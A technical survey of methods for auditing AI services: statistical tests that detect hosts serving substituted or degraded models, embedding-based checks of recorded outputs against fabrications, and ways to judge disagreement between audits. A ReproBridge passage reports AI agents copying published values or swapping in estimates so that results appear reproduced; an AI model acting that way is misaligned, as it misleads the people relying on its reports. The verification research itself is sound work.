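Gao and colleagues set the trigger level by drawing both samples from the trusted copy 1,000 times and recording how large the MMD became by chance. Their simulations used 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate. The median detection rate was 77.4% across quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made). The test was much worse at distinguishing full precision from 16-bit precision, the mildest change they tried.

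The audit then tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single host, from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 of them, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Chance is unlikely to explain that many flags. The audit used a 1% false alarm rate, corrected for the use of several sets of prompts, which would produce about 0.3 false flags in 31 tests, compared with about 1.6 at a 5% rate. To be flagged, an endpoint also had to differ from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of the model, and to fail in at least half of ten repetitions.

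The flags did not show what the hosts had changed, but the MMD gave some idea of how much. By this measure, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. On a set of programming problems, MMD correlated moderately with the difference in accuracy. Two models can have a large MMD but nearly the same accuracy if both fail almost every problem in very different ways.

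The 20 endpoints that passed may not have been faithful copies. Gao and colleagues had to compare characters instead of tokens because many hosts return only finished text, and this lowers the detection rate. Together.ai's endpoints passed every test even though the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. That disclosure may not have covered the versions tested. The paper states that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai. All these results are two years old, and hosts often change their systems.

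### The 2026 audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same test to services with much less oversight. It examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer it. The audit found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, it compared eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, with the developers' own services.

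One study used Model Equality Testing alongside a fingerprinting program, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers against a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. One advertised as GPT-4o mini looked more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly released model. Model Equality Testing flagged 40 of 66 comparisons at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance.

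Zhang and colleagues also measured both methods' error rates on endpoints they built, half serving the advertised model and half serving a substitute. Few audits of this kind include such a check, because outsiders don't know which model a real host is running.

| Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fingerprinting | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 81.3% |

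These rates come from only three kinds of substitution, so a closer imitation could go undetected more often. The choice of prompts also affects the result. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three services passed Model Equality Testing on competition mathematics but failed it on two sets of harmful requests.

The fingerprints of Gemini 2.5 Flash also matched at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, the fingerprint test identified the model correctly but missed a change that mattered greatly to users. They therefore treat a pass on both tests as a lack of evidence for substitution, not as proof that the endpoint is authentic.

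### Replaying each token

A checker that has the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and knows the random seed can work out which token the host should have picked at every step, so comparing samples of text wastes information. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, works out these expected tokens and measures how far each actual token departs from the expected choice.

It relies on a common way of sampling. The program adds a random number to each token's score, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the host and the checker add the same random numbers, so only differences in the scores can lead to a different choice. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method works as follows:

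1. Take the host's complete output and feed it, with the prompt, into the trusted copy. The copy computes its scores at every position from the text that the host actually produced, so one early mismatch does not throw off all later comparisons.
2. Add the random numbers from the shared seed and find the token with the highest total. This is the token that the checker expected.
3. Subtract the total for the host's token from the total for the expected token. The result is the token's divergence score.
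4. Cap very large scores, so that a few extreme tokens do not dominate, and average the scores over many tokens.
5. Flag the host if the average exceeds a threshold learned from honest runs.

In symbols, if ℓ is a token's score, *g* its random number, *T* the temperature, *e* the expected token and *h* the host's token, the divergence is:

δ = (ℓₑ + *T* *g*ₑ) − (ℓₕ + *T* *g*ₕ)

If the tokens match, δ is zero. If the expected token has a total of 12.4 and the host chose one with 12.3, δ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A token with a total of 7.4 would give a δ of 5.0, which is much harder to explain by rounding. An exact-match test would treat both mismatches alike.

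Karvonen and colleagues tested three openly released models on 2,000 prompts. Their honest runs used two types of GPU, alone and in groups of four, and they pooled the scores from these runs to set the threshold. They then introduced faults one at a time. The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The last three columns cover only false alarm rates below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 still means guessing.

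| Tokens averaged | 4-bit model, all false alarm rates | 4-bit model, below 1% | 8-bit cache, below 1% | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0, below 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

A 4-bit model stores its weights at a quarter of the usual precision, and an 8-bit cache stores the model's working memory of earlier text at half precision. The paper's headline result, an AUC above 0.999 for the 4-bit model within 300 tokens, comes from the first results column. The next column is more relevant to an auditor who can tolerate few false alarms. If the rescaling is the usual one, its values correspond to an average detection rate of nearly 60% with 100 tokens and about 95% with 300. The auditor can make up the shortfall by checking 1,000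 tokens, which is only a few pages of text.

More tokens did not help detect the temperature change, because the pooled threshold has to be above the scores of the noisiest hardware that counts as honest. For this model, honest runs on the older type of GPU had an average divergence of about 0.02 per token, while runs at the wrong temperature on the newer type averaged close to zero. A threshold high enough to accept the older GPU therefore also accepts the wrong temperature. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the host, Token-DiFR reliably detected even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens.

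What belongs in the pool depends partly on a judgement about what users should tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the model with another widely used software library, from Hugging Face. Setting aside tokens that the sampling rules should have excluded, these runs had an average divergence of 0.06, slightly more than the 4-bit model's 0.05. They left the runs out of the main pool because they considered the difference too large to count as noise. Another team could reasonably include them, but its threshold would then be much less sensitive. For practical use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest replacing the noise-based threshold with an explicit tolerance. This simpler approach is to run one reference system, add the largest distortion that users would accept, such as an 8-bit cache, and flag anything that diverges more.

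The way the scores are combined also affects which faults are detected. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had gone unnoticed for weeks and had made Thai or Chinese characters appear in answers to English prompts. To imitate rare faults, Karvonen and colleagues made the sampler ignore the model's scores for 1% of tokens and choose at random between the top two. On the pooled hardware, the ordinary average missed this fault because the other 99% of tokens diluted it. A version that counted only the most extreme 0.01% of scores separated faulty and honest batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such detectors side by side, which requires dividing the permitted false alarm rate among them.

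The checker needs far less text if the host also supplies compressed copies of the model's activations. The paper's other method, Activation-DiFR, compares these copies with the trusted model's activations, and it detected the 4-bit model with an AUC above 0.999 using two tokens. It requires the host to change its software, and it does not check how the host picked its tokens.

Token-DiFR needs no changes at the host when the temperature is zero, because there is no randomness to reproduce. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used it at temperature zero to check five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's scores were close to those of the full model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much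 of the gap. A high score alone therefore does not prove that a host is serving a degraded model. These results apply only at temperature zero. At other settings, the host has to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it samples.

### Measuring the distance from an idealised run

Customers cannot re-run a proprietary model because its developer keeps the weights secret. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *IMMACULATE* that the provider perform the comparison itself and prove that it did so correctly. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its full-precision model, which commits the provider to that model without revealing the weights. During normal service, it records the scores behind each answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and, after receiving an answer, asks for proof. In the experiments, the proof came from a protected area of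 a processor that can certify which program it ran.

The program compares the recorded run with an idealised one, in which the model calculates at full precision. The idealised run must follow every choice made in the recorded run, including each token and, in a mixture-of-experts model, each sub-network, so that the two don't drift apart. At every step, the program measures the total variation distance between the two runs' next-token probabilities. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two runs give to any group of tokens, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

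Rounding errors in honest runs rarely produce a large distance. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, only 0.017% of steps in honest 16-bit runs had a distance above 0.1. The share was 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% with a much smaller model in place of the Llama model. IMMACULATE therefore uses the share of steps with a large distance instead of the average distance. This requires two thresholds, one for what counts as a large distance and one for the share of such steps at which the program flags an answer.

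To choose the two thresholds, Guo and colleagues ran the honest model and an 8-bit version on a set of calibration prompts. For each definition of a large distance, they took the strictest limit on the share of large distances that still flagged more than 5% of the 8-bit answers. They then kept the pair with the lowest estimated false alarm rate. A 5% detection target is high enough because a provider has to cheat on many requests to save money, and a few certain detections will expose it.

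On new prompts, the rule detected between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions, depending on the model and the task, and between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute. The proposed audit covers about 3,000 requests a day and rejects the provider if it flags more than three answers. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and the audit flags one request in 1,000 overall, the provider has about a 35% chance of being rejected each day and roughly a two in a million chance of passing for 30 days in a row.

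The figure for honest providers is less well supported. Guo and colleagues put the false alarm rate below 0.001% per request, which would give an honest provider less than a one-in-ten-million chance of being rejected on any day. They saw no false alarms, but they tested only thousands of requests. By the rule of three, 3,000 sound requests without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 0.1%, and showing directly that it is below 0.001% would take about 300,000. They reached the lower figure with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest observed values and extends it beyond them.

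The audit depends on that extrapolation, which may be right. If the true false alarm rate were 0.1%, an honest provider would have about a 35% chance of rejection each day, the same as the cheat in the calculation. Running the audit for several weeks on a system known to be honest would be a good way to check the rate before accusing anyone.

The overhead for providers looks modest. Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but very few requests need one. The larger obstacle is that the method works only if providers agree to take part, which they are not obliged to do.

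### When only the meaning can be compared

Many checkers have neither the model's weights nor a cooperative provider, and an AI system that searches for documents and calls other tools may word its answer differently on each run. Checkers therefore often compare the meaning of the outputs. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and the embedding distance measures how far apart two lists are. On the scale used here, the distance is 0 for identical texts and around 1 for unrelated ones.

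Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested comparison with re-runs on a system that answers general-knowledge questions with Claude Sonnet 5. One party runs the system and records an output. Anyone who doubts the record reruns the same step several times, measures the embedding distance from the recorded output to each new one, and accepts the record if the median distance is within a threshold.

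To set the threshold, Alimoğlu collected three answers to each of 30 questions and used half the questions for calibration. The best threshold for separating answers to the same question from answers to different questions was 0.608. On the other half, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

This apparently excellent result came from an unrealistic test, because anyone who wanted to fake a record would be unlikely to submit an answer to a different question. When Alimoğlu had a model write confident falsehoods in reply to the right question, the threshold caught only 2 of 29, even with five re-runs for each. The typical distance from the re-runs was 0.088 for honest outputs, 0.240 for the fabrications and 0.967 for answers to other questions. The threshold was about seven times the typical honest distance because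 the only fakes used in calibration were answers to other questions.

A more basic weakness of embedding distance is that it can be small even when an answer gets the facts wrong. One fabricated answer reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles, yet its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115, because both texts were about the same battles and used much the same words. No threshold could reject that answer without also rejecting many honest ones, so checking facts requires a measure that is sensitive to factual errors.

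### Why more re-runs did not help

Adding re-runs did not help the fixed threshold catch more fabrications: it caught 3 of the 29 with one re-run, 3 with three and 2 with five. Extra re-runs give a more precise estimate of how far a recorded output typically lies from honest ones, but they do not change that distance. If a fabrication's true median distance is 0.24 and the threshold is 0.608, a hundred re-runs would only confirm that the distance is below the threshold. More re-runs would help catch a fabrication whose true distance is above the threshold but which might pass by chance with a single re-run.

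The fixed threshold is too loose for most questions because it has to suit the questions with the most variable answers, just as Token-DiFR's pooled threshold had to suit the noisiest GPU. Alimoğlu's alternative derives a new threshold for each case from the re-runs themselves. The checker measures the distance between every pair of re-runs and accepts the recorded output if:

median distance from the output to the re-runs ≤ μ + κσ

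Here μ is the mean of the distances between re-runs, σ is their standard deviation, and κ was fixed at 1. Suppose the re-runs for one question have a mean distance of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The threshold is 0.11, and an output at a distance of 0.24 fails. If the answers to another question vary more, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.28 and an output at the same distance passes.

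| Rule | Re-runs per case | Honest outputs rejected, out of 15 | Fabrications caught, out of 29 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed threshold, 0.608 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed threshold, 0.437 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Threshold from each case | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Threshold from each case | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Threshold from each case | 5 | 0 | 19 |

With five re-runs, the derived threshold caught 19 fabrications and rejected no honest outputs. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 for the difference from the fixed threshold of 0.608. Part of the gain came from the derived threshold being stricter, so Alimoğlu looked for the best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest outputs. That threshold, 0.437, caught 9 fabrications. The comparison favours the fixed rule, since nobody could have picked 0.437 without knowing which outputs were fabricated. The remaining gap between 9 and 19 is the best evidence that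 adapting the threshold to each case helps.

The derived threshold missed ten of the 29 fabrications, including the two that the fixed threshold of 0.608 caught. It also accepted one of 14 answers to different questions, all of which the fixed threshold rejected. The derived threshold can become very loose if the re-runs for a question vary widely. Rejecting any output that fails either threshold would have caught 21 of the 29 fabrications without rejecting any of the 15 honest outputs, but this combination was chosen after the fact and needs testing on new cases.

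A derived threshold is also harder to evade. A party that knows a fixed threshold can aim to stay within it, but it can't know a derived threshold exactly, because the checker calculates that from re-runs made after the party has recorded its output.

### Why few re-runs accused honest parties

The number of re-runs matters much more for the derived threshold than for the fixed one. With three re-runs, the derived threshold rejected 3 of 15 honest outputs. Three re-runs provide only three distances between pairs, whereas five provide ten. If three answers happen to be alike, the checker underestimates how much honest answers vary and sets the threshold too low. The formula for σ adds to this error because it understates the variance, on average by a third for three independent measurements and by a tenth for ten. The distances are not independent, since each re-run appears in several pairs,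 but the formula still understates their variance.

If all the re-runs are identical, the threshold is zero, and the rule rejects any output that differs from them, even an honest one. The 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs show that rare variants can occur even under greedy decoding, so five matching re-runs don't prove that every honest run would match.

The absence of false alarms with five re-runs is also weak evidence, because zero rejections in 15 honest cases are compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 18%. Under the conformal rule, five re-runs of a single case cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below one in six without further assumptions or data from other cases.

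Combining the two kinds of calibration may work better. A team could collect a few hundred honest cases and calculate how many standard deviations each output's distance lies above the mean distance between its re-runs. The conformal rule would then give a value for κ to replace the arbitrary 1. Each case would still have its own threshold, but the false alarm rate would be set using the whole calibration set. Each calibration case would need the same number of re-runs as the cases checked later, and σ would need a minimum value to handle identical re-runs. Alimoğlu suggests a related extension that turns the comparison into an e-process, so that the checker could stop re-running once the evidence was strong enough.

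### How far to trust the experiment

One researcher ran this small study with one model, one embedding model and short factual questions. The detection rate of 19 in 29 has a 95% interval from 47% to 80%. The 45 honest pairs behind the fixed threshold came from only 15 questions, so its single error is better counted as one question in 15, with an interval from about 1% to 30%. Alimoğlu did not fix the threshold of 0.608 or the number of re-runs before the study. But the value of κ came from an earlier sample, which makes the derived rule's detection rate more credible than if Alimoğlu had tuned κ on these fabrications.

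Such a calibration can easily go wrong. An earlier version of the experiment reported that a threshold of 0.359 perfectly separated honest pairs from different-question pairs, partly because Alimoğlu had chosen and tested the threshold on the same pairs. The software that sent questions to the model had also picked up settings from the computer it ran on, so two honest answers to the same question were 0.95 apart, about as far as answers to unrelated questions. Fixing the model's instructions cut the share of honest pairs rejected in the held-out data from 15.6% to 2.2%.

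## Comparing two audits or evaluations of the same system

A team can easily re-run a model or add a second monitor, so it can collect hundreds of sound comparisons and learn how much a pair normally diverges. Audits rarely provide that many comparisons. Two institutes may each test a model once, and the developer may replace the model before anyone produces a third result. Reviewers then have only one difference to judge, with no calibration set to show whether it is unusually large.

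The two audits may also have examined different things. Auditors choose their own tasks, prompts and scoring rules, and one may see internal records that the other cannot. Suppose one auditor accepts a company's statement that few employees can copy its model, while another inspects the access logs and finds that many can. Their findings conflict because they relied on different evidence, not because of chance.

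Laboratories that measure weights or temperatures also have little data when they compare results. Each laboratory therefore states how uncertain its own result is, and they judge the gap between results against those uncertainties.

### The normalised difference

The usual measure is the normalised error, or *E*ₙ:

*E*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results, and *U* is the expanded uncertainty of a result, usually two standard errors. The range within *U* of a result should include the true value about 95% of the time. ISOBudgets' *How to Calculate Normalized Error*, a guide for calibration laboratories, treats a normalized error above 1 in absolute value as unsatisfactory and needing investigation. Laboratories normally compare a result with a trusted reference value, but AI auditors seldom have one, so *x*₂ is the other audit's result.

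Suppose two audits give an AI system pass rates of 62% and 70%, each on its own set of 200 tasks. The standard errors are 3.4 and 3.2 points, so the expanded uncertainties are 6.9 and 6.5 points. The size of *E*ₙ is 8 / √(6.9² + 6.5²) ≈ 0.85, which is too small to flag. With 500 tasks in each audit, the same gap gives 1.34, which is large enough to flag.

| Tasks in each audit | Size of *E*ₙ for 62% and 70% | Smallest gap that raises a flag | Chance of a flag if the true gap is 8 points |
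|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.42 | 18.9 points | 13% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 9.4 points | 38% |
| 500 | 1.34 | 6.0 points | 75% |

If the stated uncertainties are right and the true pass rates are equal, the false alarm rate is about 5% in every row. The detection rate varies much more. With 50 tasks each, the two audits would usually appear to agree even if the true pass rates were 8 points apart.

Frahm and Wright (2022) describe the same weakness in metrology in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*. A laboratory with unstable measurements can pass more easily because its larger uncertainty shrinks *E*ₙ. They favour newer criteria that allow a third outcome, "inconclusive", and found that some past passes would become inconclusive under them. The 200-task audits are also inconclusive. An equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points would not show that they agree, since the 90% interval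 for the gap runs from 0.2 to 15.8 points. Auditors can avoid much of the confusion by working out the third column of the table before they start and publishing it with their results.

### When both audits use the same tasks

The formula is valid only if the errors in the two results are unrelated. If both audits use the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and this part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The formula then overstates the uncertainty of the gap and misses real differences.

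For pass-or-fail tasks, the correction uses *c*, the number of tasks on which the audits conflict, as McNemar's test does. On 200 shared tasks, pass rates of 62% and 70% mean 124 and 140 passes, a difference of 16. The expanded uncertainty of the gap in pass rates is then 2√(*c* − 16²/200) / 200.

| Conflicting tasks | Passed only in the first audit | Passed only in the second audit | Gap divided by its expanded uncertainty |
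|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 4 | 20 | 1.68 |
| 64 | 24 | 40 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 37 | 53 | 0.85 |

The last row is roughly what unrelated results would produce, and it matches the ordinary formula. Two audits of one system should conflict much less often than that, because both will usually find the same tasks hard. With 24 conflicts, the ratio is twice as high, which is clearly enough to flag. The auditors can calculate this ratio only if they exchange results for each task, which is a good reason to publish more than the overall score.

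### What the formula leaves out

An uncertainty based on the number of tasks covers only chance. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, a study of how well AI agents can reproduce published experiments, write any measurement as:

*Y* = μ + *D* + ε

Here μ is the average value a faithful test would give, *D* is a lasting shift caused by a difference in procedure, and ε is random variation. Repeating a test reduces the effect of ε but not that of *D*. If two auditors use prompts that shift the score by different amounts, *E*ₙ keeps growing as tasks are added. The flag then marks a real difference, but one that comes from the prompts and may not reflect a mistake or a change in the system.

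Laboratories limit *D* by agreeing on the method. *PT Standard Operating Procedure 1* (2023), a draft from the American standards institute NIST, covers comparisons between weights and measures laboratories. Participants normally agree to use the same procedure, and those who use another need comparable uncertainties. They also measure the same object, which must have a record of stability and an independent reference value, whereas an AI system that its developer keeps updating has neither.

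One NIST precaution is to have a "pivot" laboratory measure the object at the beginning and end of the exercise, to show whether it changed in between. AI auditors could easily do something similar by running a fixed set of prompts before the first audit and after the second. This would not catch every change, but if the answers clearly shifted, the auditors would have reason to be cautious about blaming each other's methods.

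### Joint tests by government institutes

The best evidence on how much method matters comes from three joint tests published by the international network of AI safety institutes. The first was the American, British and Singaporean test of Llama-3.1 405B described earlier, for which the institutes met weekly and recorded their settings. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points until they corrected the parsing and length-limit problems.

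The International Network of AI Safety Institutes gives margins of ±0.5 points for the American score and ±0.6 for the British one but doesn't define them. Both match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. If the margins are standard errors, *E*ₙ between Singapore and the United States was about 3.3 before the correction and 0.14 after it.

The institutes described the corrected results as aligned, but the British score was 94.8% and the American score was 96.4%, which puts *E*ₙ at about 1.02. Since both institutes used the same problems, the paired ratio is probably higher. The British institute seems to have used different worked examples, which could account for the 1.6-point gap. A strict rule would still have flagged this difference, which the institutes accepted.

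The three institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving them, and the model scored 82.7. *E*ₙ between the British and American scores is about 9, but neither score is wrong, because they measure how the model performs with different amounts of help.

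An auditor could allow for this by adding the variation between methods to the uncertainty. The three SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If prompts mattered as much in the example with 500 tasks, including that variation in both uncertainties would lower *E*ₙ from 1.34 to 0.55. This is reasonable if the question is whether two different methods support the same broad conclusion. But as Frahm and Wright's criticism implies, auditors who disclose little about their methods could then claim a large allowance. Three scores are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies, which shows readers the variation directly.

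The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and safety in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), its report on the language tests, lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise led the organisers to use two AI judges instead of one in the next exercise. After feedback from the earlier round, they also kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet to avoid influencing the annotators.

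Seah and colleagues' report on the third exercise, from July 2025, describes two tests. In one, agents handled tasks that involved fraud or sensitive information, in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and the other institutes mostly translated tasks and labelled the results, so this test did not compare independent evaluations, but it did show how far verdicts on the same records can differ. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some of these disagreements were about definitions. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

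Human annotators also disagreed over whether some tasks, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, were harmful at all. Each language had only 156 tasks, each run once, so a difference of 2 points amounted to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact scores.

The cybersecurity test was better designed to find causes. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia first agreed on a baseline: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same two kinds of programming tool. They then changed one setting at a time and held the others constant.

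| Difference in method | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer parsing and length limits | GSM8K | 6.3 points for Singapore |
| Examples, reasoning and instructions | SQuAD2.0 | Up to 9.4 points |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Cybersecurity | Lower at high temperatures for one model, little change for the other |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Cybersecurity | Almost none |
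| Wording of the agent's prompt | Cybersecurity | No significant effect |
| Removing one programming tool | Cybersecurity | No significant effect |

These results don't provide a general list of important settings. Prompts had a large effect in one test and almost none in another. One model was insensitive to temperature, possibly because its other settings already limited its randomness. South Korea varied the temperature for a different model in the fraud test and also found no significant effect. Auditors therefore need to try a few variations on the system they are testing before they can say which differences in method are harmless.

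Faults in the test environment can also cause two audits to diverge. According to the website summary of Seah and colleagues' work, the agents ran into bugs such as missing files on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but two auditors whose copies of the environment had different bugs could easily get different scores. Clerical errors are another possible cause. The temperature-sensitive model is listed as Model F in the same summary but as Model E in the full report. Auditors should therefore check for such errors before theorizing about the system.

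*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) finds no joint exercise published after these three and notes that the United States did not take part in the third. Participants in all three shared plans and talked frequently. The exercises show which differences in method can change a score, but auditors who worked separately would probably diverge more.

### How often a second team gets a different number

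ReproBridge gives a rough idea of what happens when teams work separately. Wang and colleagues chose 1,463 published results from 36 papers at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Their protocol had five people repeat each experiment on separate servers, starting from the original researchers' code but not reusing one another's scripts. They then checked whether each published number was compatible with the five new ones.

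A published number counted as compatible if it differed from the mean of the five reruns by no more than 3.04 times their standard deviation, or 1% of the mean if that was larger. If the results follow a bell curve, chance alone should put no more than about 5% of sound results outside that margin. The teams managed to run the experiments behind 1,212 of the results, and 183 of those, or 15%, fell outside it. These were research results and not safety audits, but the teams could see the original code, which auditors often can't.

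The same margin can be used to flag divergence between audits if one auditor can repeat the test. Suppose five runs give pass rates of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%. Their mean is 62% and their standard deviation is 1.58 points. The margin is 3.04 times the standard deviation, or 4.8 points, so another auditor's result of 70% is well outside it. Five runs are enough because the method assumes that results follow a bell curve. The conformal rule would need 19 runs for the same false alarm rate. With fewer than five runs, the margin quickly becomes too wide to be useful, as the multiplier rises to 5.0 with three runs and 15.6 with two.

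### Two AI auditors with the same evidence

An AI agent can match a published result without running the experiment properly. In the main part of their study, Wang and colleagues had AI agents reproduce 1,029 of the results. Some agents copied a published value or replaced a measurement with an estimate, so an AI auditor examined the code and logs behind every number that matched. To test how much the audit's outcome depended on the auditor, they gave the same matching results to both Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude. The table covers the runs in which the agents started from the original, often incomplete code.

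| Agent that ran the experiments | Matching results | Rejected by Codex | Rejected by Claude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |

For Sonnet 5, Codex rejected 51 of 838 results and Claude rejected 4. We cannot tell from these totals how many results both rejected. Even if Codex rejected all four that Claude did, their agreement on rejections, calculated as for monitors A and B, was at most 15%. Their overall agreement was at least 93%, because both accepted nearly everything.

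Two people then reviewed 818 outcomes from eight of the papers, including outcomes that neither auditor had flagged. They judged 39 to be invalid. Codex had caught 31 of these and Claude 24, and each had wrongly rejected 4 of the 779 valid ones. On this sample, Codex was both stricter and more accurate, and the difference came from violations that Claude missed.

That does not settle the case of 51 and 4. In the human-reviewed sample, Codex rejected 29 of the results obtained from the original code and Claude rejected 24, a far smaller gap. The sample pools all the outcomes from a few papers, and several outcomes can rest on the same evidence, so it may contain few of the Sonnet 5 cases on which the auditors disagreed. A review of those cases would have been more informative.

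Wang and colleagues' main conclusion, that cleaned-up code with instructions helps agents reproduce results, held for every agent under both auditors. But the size of the benefit depended on the auditor. For Sonnet 5 it was 17.0 percentage points with Codex as auditor and 12.5 with Claude, and for Opus 5 it was 6.1 and 2.9. Someone deciding whether to clean up code could ignore this disagreement, but it matters for estimating how much Opus 5 would gain.

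### Two official reviews of the same employers

Official reviews can diverge just as widely. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists incomplete documentation and inadequate reviews of the bias audits among the findings.

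The city examined 32 companies and flagged one compliance issue. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These counts come from a secondary source, AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

The two counts may not be comparable as shares of companies (3% against 53%), because one company could account for several instances and a potential violation is a weaker finding than an established one. The reviews were also not independent, since the state set out to assess the city's work. A proper comparison would list each company and each legal requirement, and record what both reviewers concluded and on what evidence. Even without that comparison, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 1 and 17. The reviewers must have looked for different things, applied different standards, or overlooked different amounts.

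Audits that end in written findings generally need this kind of matching before anyone counts disagreements. If one report mentions a weakness and the other does not, the second auditor may never have looked for it. The audits disagree only if the second auditor checked and found nothing.

### Materiality

Auditors of company accounts use materiality to decide which discrepancies deserve attention. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to change a decision by someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors usually set a threshold when they plan the work, often as a percentage of profit or assets. An error below that threshold can still be material if, for instance, it turns a loss into a reported profit.

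In AI audits, whether a gap is material depends on where the results lie as well as how far apart they are. Suppose a company will release a system only if its pass rate is at least 60%. Pass rates of 62% and 70% both allow the release, so the gap is immaterial to that decision. If the requirement is 65%, only the 70% result allows the release, so the gap is material even though *E*ₙ is only 0.85 with 200 tasks per audit. Conversely, with 5,000 separate tasks per audit, results of 62% and 65% give an *E*ₙ of 1.56, but the gap is immaterial if the requirement is 60%, because both results meet it.

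*E*ₙ and materiality therefore need separate triggers. A material gap with a low *E*ₙ means the audits were too small to support the decision, and the auditors should test more before looking for a cause. An immaterial gap with a high *E*ₙ can often wait, although it may reveal a flaw in method that will matter in later audits.

Materiality is harder to apply to findings that are not numbers, and it can itself cause auditors to disagree. Wang and colleagues' auditors could reject a result only if the violation materially affected the measurement. Two auditors could find the same irregularity in the code and still disagree about whether its effect was material.

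### What audit laws require

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The requirement, part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), takes effect in January 2028 at the earliest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and, if not, explain each deviation. The Act also sets rules for access, record-keeping and the publication of audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

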